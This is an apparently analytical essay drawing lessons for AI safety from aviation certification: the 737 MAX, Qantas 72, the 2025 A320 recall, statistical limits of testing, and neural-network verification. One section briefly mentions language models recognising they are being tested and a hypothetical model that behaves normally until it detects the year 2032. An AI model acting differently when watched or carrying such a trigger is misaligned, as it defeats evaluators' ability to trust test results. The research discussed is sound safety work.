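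The Joint Authorities Technical Review nevertheless defended delegation in principle. Most aviation authorities use it to get expertise they lack, and the team held that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the authority stays involved. Aviation's record supports this to some extent. In the five years before the review, airliners averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. The team thought supervision had failed on the MAX. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. Those employees also had to try to settle problems inside Boeing before taking them to the FAA's experts. The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

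Commercial pressure would remain even if the FAA took the work back. In February 2019 the FAA's own specialists rejected Boeing's plan to remove some of the lightning protection from the wings of the 787. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers overruled the specialists a week later. An authority that keeps a decision still needs managers who will listen to its engineers. Outside auditors for AI companies will also need access, expertise and independence.

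Both the FAA and Boeing suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found no violations in Boeing's handling of MCAS. The House staff took this as evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed. The chair of the international team concluded more mildly that compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety" when systems interact in ways that the rule-makers did not foresee.

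### The 2020 law and delegation today

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed its conditions for airliners:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail.
- The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them.
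- The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with these employees' work.

The second change targets the four-second assumption, but it still depends on someone recognising that a feature is critical, which Boeing and the FAA failed to do with MCAS.

The FAA also delegates a different kind of task, issuing the airworthiness certificate that every new aircraft needs before delivery. It took this task over from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In July 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reported that the agency had returned the task to Boeing for both models. Since September 2025, Boeing and the FAA had taken weekly turns issuing the certificates, and the FAA said that both were making similar findings. Before deciding, the agency reviewed Boeing's production and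 quality systems, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026).

Having Boeing's and the government's inspectors take weekly turns was a useful test of whether Boeing's are as strict. But these inspectors check whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is fit to fly. They do not review the design again, so in 2018 a careful inspector from either group could have passed a new MAX with MCAS working exactly as approved.

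## Corrupted data in flight computers: Qantas 72 and the Airbus A320 recall

MCAS on the 737 MAX acted on data from a single sensor. Airbus designed its flight computers to compare several sources before moving a control surface, yet in 2008 and again in 2025 an Airbus in level flight pitched down without a command from its pilots. Nobody died in either incident. False data reached the controls in the first and probably in the second.

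### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. Three identical units measured its airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and motion, and sent the values to the flight control computers. One unit began mixing false values, called spikes, into its data. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and the crew soon received warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reconstructs the rest of the flight.

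After two minutes the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain brought it back up. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less steeply, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first drop.

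### A gap of 1.2 seconds

The computers checked the three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second. For most measurements they used the middle one of the three values, which a single faulty unit cannot push far. This did not suit the angle of attack, because two of the three sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, with two protections:

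- If a value differed too much from the middle one for more than a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as value 1 or 2 strayed too far, the computers went on using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.

When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers took one new average without checking it against anything. They did not exclude a unit for a spike shorter than a second, and if another spike was present when they took the new average, they included it. The values below come from Airbus's simulation of the first pitch-down, except for the length of the first spike, which is only an example.

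| Time | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s, first spike begins | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 0.5 s, first spike is over | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 s, second spike is present | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26°, unchecked |

The third unit was working normally, so the middle value would have been about 2.3 degrees throughout. The false reading of 26 degrees triggered two automatic functions, which together moved the tail control surface by 10 degrees. Stall protection contributed 4 degrees, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed contributed 6. The captain's stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

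Airbus introduced the gap while correcting an earlier problem. It had first used the A320's method, which had no memory period. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control system, the two right-hand sensors were briefly wrong and the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. Airbus then redesigned the method and added the memory period. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest time an aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so it made the computers take a new value after that.

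Airbus then repeated its safety assessment, simulations and tests. The final assessment ran to more than 2,000 pages and correctly listed the danger of a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. But the analysts concluded that this could happen only if two units gave wrong data at once. They knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in their experience there were very few on any one flight. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the ways its product could fail. In terms of the eight steps, the description of the environment was incomplete, and validation did not reveal the gap. A regulator was unlikely to notice it either, because, as EASA told the investigators, an authority would not normally look closely at a change of this kind.

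### What the other defences did

The A330 has three primary flight control computers, and each could take over from another. This redundancy did not prevent the second pitch-down, because all three used the same rule to process angle-of-attack data.

Each computer also has two channels, one that calculates the commands and another that repeats the calculation and compares the results. The channels disagreed during the first pitch-down, but only because they read the sensors at slightly different moments and so began using the false value at different times. The first computer gave up control of the tail surface, and another took over within seconds and commanded the next pitch-down. The system then switched to a simpler mode without stall protection, so only the 6-degree function could still respond to a spike.

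The limits on the automatic functions worked better. The 6-degree function operated only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted. Below 500 feet, stall protection activated only after two seconds of high readings, and by then the one-second rule would have excluded the faulty unit. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even when the pilots did nothing.

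Largely for this reason, the ATSB classed the event as hazardous rather than catastrophic. It was the only such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which the investigators noted was within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous failures. This comparison is generous, because even if the true rate were exactly at the limit, which would produce an average of 2.8 events in 28 million hours, there would be a 23 percent chance of seeing one or none. The limit is also meant for random failures, whereas the gap in the rule was a design mistake. The observed rate was 36 times Airbus's own target for this failure, which was 10⁻⁹ per hour.

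### Radiation and flipped bits

The faulty unit probably mislabelled its measurements, so the flight computers received some other value labelled as angle of attack. The ATSB could not establish why. It judged a programming mistake, a broken part, vibration, heat and radio interference unlikely. One remaining possibility was a high-energy particle striking a chip, but the ATSB had too little evidence to confirm or exclude it.

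Such particles arrive constantly from space, and in bursts from the Sun. One that hits a chip can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. For example, the number 2 in eight binary digits, or bits, is 00000010. If the third bit from the left flips, the number becomes 34 (00100010). Engineers call such a flip a single event upset. It usually leaves the chip undamaged, so the chip works again after a restart and technicians find nothing wrong with it. The Qantas unit behaved this way, but so do units with other intermittent faults.

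Error-correcting memory protects against flipped bits by storing check bits calculated from the data. Each check bit covers a different selection of the data bits, so the pattern of mismatches shows which bit has flipped, and the memory flips it back. Four check bits are enough to correct any single flip in an eight-bit number. But a particle can flip several bits at once, and the check bits protect only what is in the memory. If a processor attaches an intact number to the wrong label, the check bits will still match the number and won't reveal the error.

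A flipped bit is a random failure whose rate engineers can estimate, but the software's design determines how it handles the wrong number. The rate varies with radiation. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *The Sun's fury could spoil your next holiday* (2026) reports that a study led by the University of Surrey found that radiation at cruising altitude rises dramatically during extreme solar events. The researchers propose a radiation scale to help airlines decide when to reroute or ground flights, according to Thompson's *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule* (2026).

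Solar storms weaken the case for redundancy because they affect every computer on board at once. If a storm makes upsets a hundred times more frequent in each of two computers, upsets that hit both within the same short interval become ten thousand times more frequent.

### The A320 in 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, whose text appears on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site.

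Suspicion fell on the Elevator Aileron Computer (ELAC), which controls the elevators on the tail and the ailerons on the wings. The A320 has two ELACs, and other computers can take over if they fail. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and likely happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other. The autopilot stayed on and corrected it. If this account is right, the computer's own protection against corrupted data failed, and redundancy then worked, but too late to keep a wrong command from reaching the tail.

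On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of the event showed intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar-physics centre SIDC, calls a particle strike the most likely trigger. The researchers in Thompson's article go further and treat the incident as proof that the danger is real. The official documents are more cautious. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), issued in July, still describes an ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

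The NTSB published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026 (AeroInside, 2026, *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*), and the investigation was still open in late 2026. Investigators had examined the ELACs at Thales, which makes them, and had sent other components to their manufacturers. Thales told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). A flipped bit leaves so little trace that the investigators may never be able to prove one occurred.

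The worst case was more serious on the A320 than on the A330. EASA warned that the tail control surface might move far enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure, so limits on the computer's authority might not contain the fault.

### Back to the previous version

On the day of Airbus's announcement, EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legal order that bars anyone from operating an affected aircraft without complying. Airlines had to replace ELAC version L104 with the earlier L103+ before the next flight after 29 November, but they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

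About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. According to ch-aviation (2025), mechanics could reload the earlier software on newer aircraft within a few hours, while some older ones needed different hardware. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for a fix by 1 December.

The order could be this precise because Airbus and the airlines knew which version each aircraft carried. The loadable form of L104 has part number 3945129118, and that of L103+ has 3945129117. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), the notice to airlines, lists the combinations in which L104 was a problem, including A321s with upturned wingtips and A320s with a function that reduces the load on the wings. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 might need work. The agency estimated three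 hours of labour for each.

By going back, airlines also lost whatever L104 had improved. Neither authority's directive describes the improvement, but Airbus's title for the modification includes the words "supporting safety beyond standard". L104 may be another case, like the A340 redesign of 1991, in which an intended improvement introduced a new weakness. In July 2026 EASA began to accept later approved versions as well as L103+.

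An earlier version is not always available. After the Lion Air crash, airlines had no safer version of MCAS to reload.

### How one incident reaches the whole fleet

The A320 recall began with a report of the JetBlue incident. The NTSB learned of the incident the same day and opened an investigation the next. US airlines must also report certain malfunctions to the FAA, and JetBlue named the second ELAC in its report, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025). The emergency directives came 29 days after the incident.

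Reporting had worked less well before Qantas 72. The same unit, on the same aircraft, had produced similar symptoms in September 2006. Mechanics tested it, found no fault and left it in place. Qantas recorded a unit's serial number in its fault database only if mechanics removed the unit. The manufacturers told the ATSB that they would probably not hear about a problem if ground tests found nothing. These practices were normal in the industry, but they work badly for faults that disappear after a restart. Only three cases are known in 128 million hours of operation, and two involved this unit, which suggests that its hardware was unusually susceptible.

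After the accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. On 27 December 2008, a unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way. The crew shut off its air data within 28 seconds, and the nose did not drop. Airbus later redesigned the angle-of-attack method for the whole fleet.

The ATSB is independent of manufacturers, airlines and regulators, and does not assign blame. It published its first findings on Qantas 72 within six weeks and its final report after three years. It cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but recipients must respond within 90 days. Independent investigators can question a manufacturer's analysis but often cannot produce it on their own. The ATSB depended on Airbus for the simulations that explained the pitch-downs, and the NTSB investigation drew on Airbus's assessment of the ELAC.

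Regulators can compel action before anyone has proved the cause. The FAA skipped the usual public consultation and acted because the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop" on other aircraft of the same design. This reasoning suits software especially well because every copy of a version contains the same mistakes.

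## Why testing and duplicate programs cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The mistake in the A330's angle-of-attack rule caused one accident in 28 million flight hours, and manufacturers fly a new aircraft for far fewer hours than that before selling it. The limit for catastrophic failures is even stricter, at one in a billion hours. Engineers have hoped to show that software meets this limit by testing a program for long enough, or by running several separately written programs that can outvote each other's mistakes.

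### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which equals 5 percent when λn = ln 20, or about 3. A program with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of getting through n hours cleanly. So after n failure-free hours, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that

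λ < 3/n.

To show by testing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, developers need three billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years for one unit, or a century for 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers then correct the fault, the corrected program is strictly a new one, and the count starts again.

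Testing can show that software meets a modest failure target. If an elevator function is allowed to fail once in 200 uncontrolled movements, which is a SIL 2 requirement, about 600 trials without a failure are enough.

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, as aviation requires. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, used a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take ten billion hours of testing on average, which is 1.14 million years with one computer or 114 years with 10,000 running at once. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, also examined what other kinds of evidence could add.

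The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that someone notices every failure and, most importantly, that test conditions match use. A billion hours of simulated flight would not have revealed the error in the A330's software if the simulated sensors never produced two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Littlewood and Strigini add that the same program can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another.

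Simulation can speed up testing. A thousand computers, each simulating flight a hundred times faster than real time, would complete three billion hours in about three and a half years. In their 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The main doubt then is whether the simulation is accurate and whether the test oracle, the program or person that judges each answer, is always right.

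### Correcting faults and extrapolating

Developers usually correct faults as they find them, and they can use reliability growth models to predict from the lengthening gaps between failures how reliable the program has become. These models work for ordinary targets but need too much testing for strict ones, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to appear. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold.

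They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If one such fault could bring down an aircraft, its rate would be more than twenty times the limit for catastrophic failures, and testers would almost certainly never see it.

Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to six programs from an earlier NASA experiment. Even if the model's trend continued perfectly, the last fault that developers had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

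### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor may have reasons to trust a program before testing it. Bayesian methods express this trust as a starting degree of belief, which test results then raise or lower. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an assessor starts with no knowledge and the program runs for t hours without failing, the assessor should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without failing.

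A better starting point needs justification, and experts can rarely defend a full probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian methods need only a limited statement, such as that the program is 90 percent likely to have no dangerous fault. They then use the most pessimistic distribution consistent with that statement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents an early case of this approach, based on one expert's claim.

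The table compares the two starting points after a million failure-free hours. In the right-hand column, the remaining 10 percent of belief is assigned to whichever failure rate gives the worst forecast.

| Further hours | Chance of no failure, no prior knowledge | Chance of no failure, 90% prior belief in no dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | at least 97.4% |
| 10 million | 9% | at least 92.7% |
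| 90 million | 1.1% | at least 90.5% |

Ninety million hours is roughly the life of a large fleet. Over that period, nearly all the confidence comes from the expert's 90 percent, and a million hours of testing adds half a percentage point.

The argument therefore depends on where the 90 percent comes from. The obvious source is a careful development process, and Littlewood and Strigini say that good practice is evidence that a program may be free of faults, rather than evidence that its failure rate is below a particular figure. But even a perfect track record is limited evidence. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds again is 11/12, or about 92 percent. It is also hard to know that the first ten programs met a target of 10⁻⁹.

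A failure removes much of this support because it shows that the program is not free of faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, with detailed enough prior beliefs, further operation without failure can rebuild confidence about a limited period ahead, but conservative confidence that the program will never fail again falls to zero.

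Tests may also resemble each other, so a long clean run may partly repeat the same easy conditions. If an assessor allows for this possibility and has little other evidence, more clean tests can eventually lower a conservative estimate of confidence in the software, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). However, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) identifies prior beliefs under which allowing for such dependence hardly changes the result.

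Some engineers conclude from these results that design mistakes should not be given probabilities at all. Others cite the two 1993 papers to defend DO-178B, which never required them. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They want the probabilities calculated because the result may show that there is little ground for confidence, and society can then decide openly whether to accept the risk. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Their position seems the most useful one for AI, where the evidence varies even more.

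### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. With such independence, fairly ordinary programs could together meet the target of one failure in a billion hours.

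In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

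Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The researchers rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and the evidence was strong enough to reject it at a much higher level.

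Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. Several students remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. Four others compared cosines instead of angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Programs from both universities failed on the same tests, so contact between classmates does not explain the result.

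Programs can fail together even without making the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are difficult, each of two programs fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail once in a million inputs. In fact they fail together with probability

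0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴,

which is a hundred times higher, even though neither program influences the other.

### The dispute, and what diversity still buys

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, the programmers were students and the development process was casual. They pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams rarely made identical mistakes. They argued that a more disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

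Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group used 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's, and also found that failures were not independent.

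The reply is convincing about independence, but it cannot show how professional teams would do on a large system. Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming was useless, and their data show a benefit. A single program failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, while groups of three with a majority vote failed on about 4 in 100,000, which is about 17 times better. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have been more than 600 times better than a single program.

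Voting reduced the NASA programs' failure rate about thirtyfold, from 6 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000. In an earlier UCLA experiment, it reduced the rate only from 27 to 20 percent, although the 100 inputs may have been unusually difficult. The gain varies so much that a manufacturer can't assume a figure for a new system, and measuring the gain is no easier than testing a single program. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can disprove that versions fail independently but can never establish it. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

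Two programs can also be useful without a vote if the system has a safe state. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they kept disagreeing, because the aircraft could still land without it. Swedish railways used the same idea, turning the signals red when the programs disagreed. Comparing the programs catches any mistake they do not share.

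Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. But these programs will not necessarily fail independently, because models with similar training may share mistakes, as the students did.

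### A billion uses a day

The 3/n rule applies to test prompts as well as to hours. A prompt is the text a user gives a model, and a test is clean if the model does not show the dangerous behaviour. The last column assumes a billion uses a day.

| Clean test prompts | Failure rate below (95% confidence) | Failures per day the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
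| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. A billion uses a day is realistic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone. The acceptable rate depends on the harm. Three thousand failures a day would hardly matter if they were clumsy answers, but would be a disaster if they were usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

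An AI model used a billion times a day reaches three billion uses in three days, which no airliner could do. But by then the public has done the testing, and nobody has checked every answer. Tests are also less likely to match real use than in aviation, because people who want harmful answers search for prompts that work, and a random sample of ordinary conversations contains few such attempts. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested.

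### Estimating rare failures of language models

Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model complies with each harmful request, which may be tiny but not zero, instead of only recording whether it refuses. The highest probability in a set of requests tends to rise as the set grows, and they found that this rise follows a regular curve. They fit the curve to the ten riskiest requests in a small set and extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger one.

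They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of set sizes, 72 percent of forecasts for the single riskiest request were that close, and 34 percent of all forecasts for that request were too low. Forecasts this accurate can warn a developer of trouble, but they are too rough to certify a failure rate. Most of these tests also used the probability of one specific harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer.

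The method assumes that the small and large sets come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. A forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, adds that the curve may reflect variation among the prompts in a collection more than variation in the model's answers.

Random sampling can miss a behaviour completely if the tests never include its trigger. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He therefore favours methods that examine a model's internal workings. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried such methods on tiny models of one to four layers, estimating how often a model would produce a particular word or word fragment whose probability was between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

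One existing method splits the model's internal signals into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Another searches for inputs that trigger the event and often finds none, so it estimates zero. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into more likely steps. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, could become nine steps that each succeed one time in ten. Their method was usually more accurate than the best older method. But when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety assessor might, the older method's tendency to overestimate became an advantage.

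Liu and colleagues use a related idea on full-sized models. Measuring a behaviour with a probability around 10⁻⁵ may take about a million ordinary samples. Their method pauses while the model is writing many answers to the same prompt and uses the model's internal signals to judge which answers are heading towards the behaviour. It writes several continuations of those answers and drops some of the others. It also tracks how much probability each answer represents, so the estimate is correct on average. In their experiments, this gave more reliable estimates than ordinary sampling.

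The result applies to one prompt at a time, and another program usually has to classify each finished answer as harmful or harmless. If that program wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, and the harmful behaviour occurs once in a million answers, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case.

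## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a neural network

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range. The best-studied case for neural networks in aviation is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder.

Once a second, the system picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. It bases the choice on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions, which *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) defines as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100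 feet vertically.

### From a table to 45 networks

The designers worked out the advice in advance, using an optimisation program that scored every piece of advice in millions of possible situations and stored the scores in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Leaving out situations where the scores hardly varied cut it to just over 2 gigabytes, which covered 120 million situations with five scores each. That was still too big for the older computers already certified for aircraft, which would need it to be under about 120 megabytes.

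Julian and his co-authors therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as looking up a score in the table. They then replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until loss of vertical separation (nine values). Each small network has five inputs and about 11,000 trained numbers. The total size stayed about the same, and because each situation needs only one of the networks, the calculation became slightly faster than the table lookup.

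In ten million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was practically the same with the networks (1.45 × 10⁻⁴) as with the table (1.47 × 10⁻⁴). But a network also accepts values between the table's entries, so even checking all 120 million entries would leave those values unchecked.

In 2017, the networks were a prototype and a possible replacement for the table, which was still the focus of ACAS Xu development. It is harder to establish which form the approved standard uses, so the results below are not evidence about equipment in service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US transport report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for uses such as collision avoidance.

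### How Reluplex searches

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented an algorithm for proving properties of such networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by trained weights and adds the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs zero. Engineers call this rule a ReLU and call a neuron active when it outputs its sum.

If someone knew which neurons were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard method called simplex could quickly find out whether they allow a forbidden output. But each ACAS Xu network in the study has 300 such neurons, each either active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

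Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. To prove that no input in a region gives a forbidden output, it searches for one that does. It starts with values for the network's variables that may contradict each other and repairs them one at a time.

A network with two neurons is enough to show this. Neuron 1 receives the input x, neuron 2 receives −x, and the network's output y is the sum of their outputs. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and y must stay below 0.5.

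| Step | x | Neuron 1 in | Neuron 1 out | Neuron 2 in | Neuron 2 out | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not the sum of the neurons' outputs |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Neuron 1 receives 0 but gives out 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Neuron 1 should receive x |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Neuron 2 should receive −x |
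| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The search has found a counterexample, x = 0.5, without ever having to guess which neurons are active.

Now let x lie between −1 and 1, and forbid only outputs of 1.5 or more. Each neuron can give out at most 1, so these limits alone allow y to reach 2 and settle nothing. Reluplex then splits the problem on neuron 1:

- If neuron 1 is active, x is at least 0. Neuron 2 then receives a number no greater than 0 and gives out 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
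- If neuron 1 is inactive, x is at most 0 and neuron 1 gives out 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case allows an output of 1.5, which proves that none of the infinitely many inputs in the range can produce it. Splitting on one neuron also settled the other, and the same thing happens in larger networks. Katz and colleagues split on a neuron only after five attempts to repair it, and often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled the rest.

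They also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. On eight simple questions with a four-hour limit on each, the best of five existing general-purpose solvers answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

### Ten properties and their violations

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on many.

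| Situation | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Penalty for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timed out | 110 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23 |
| Intruder close ahead, approaching | Advice is to turn | 42 | All hold | 8 |
| Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly | Advice is to turn | 42 | All hold | 3 |
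| Large vertical separation | Advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Advice is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| Four other situations | A particular piece of advice | 4 | All hold | 89 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 succeeded, 36 found a violation and five ran out of time. The completed checks took about ten days of computing.

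The violation after weak-left advice was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights that the proofs depend on, so every proof for that network would have to be run again.

The researchers judged the other 35 violations acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. The researchers had written a property that the system did not need. Their explanation is plausible, but the case shows that a failed proof can lead engineers to change the requirement instead of the network, which is safe only if they have a good reason.

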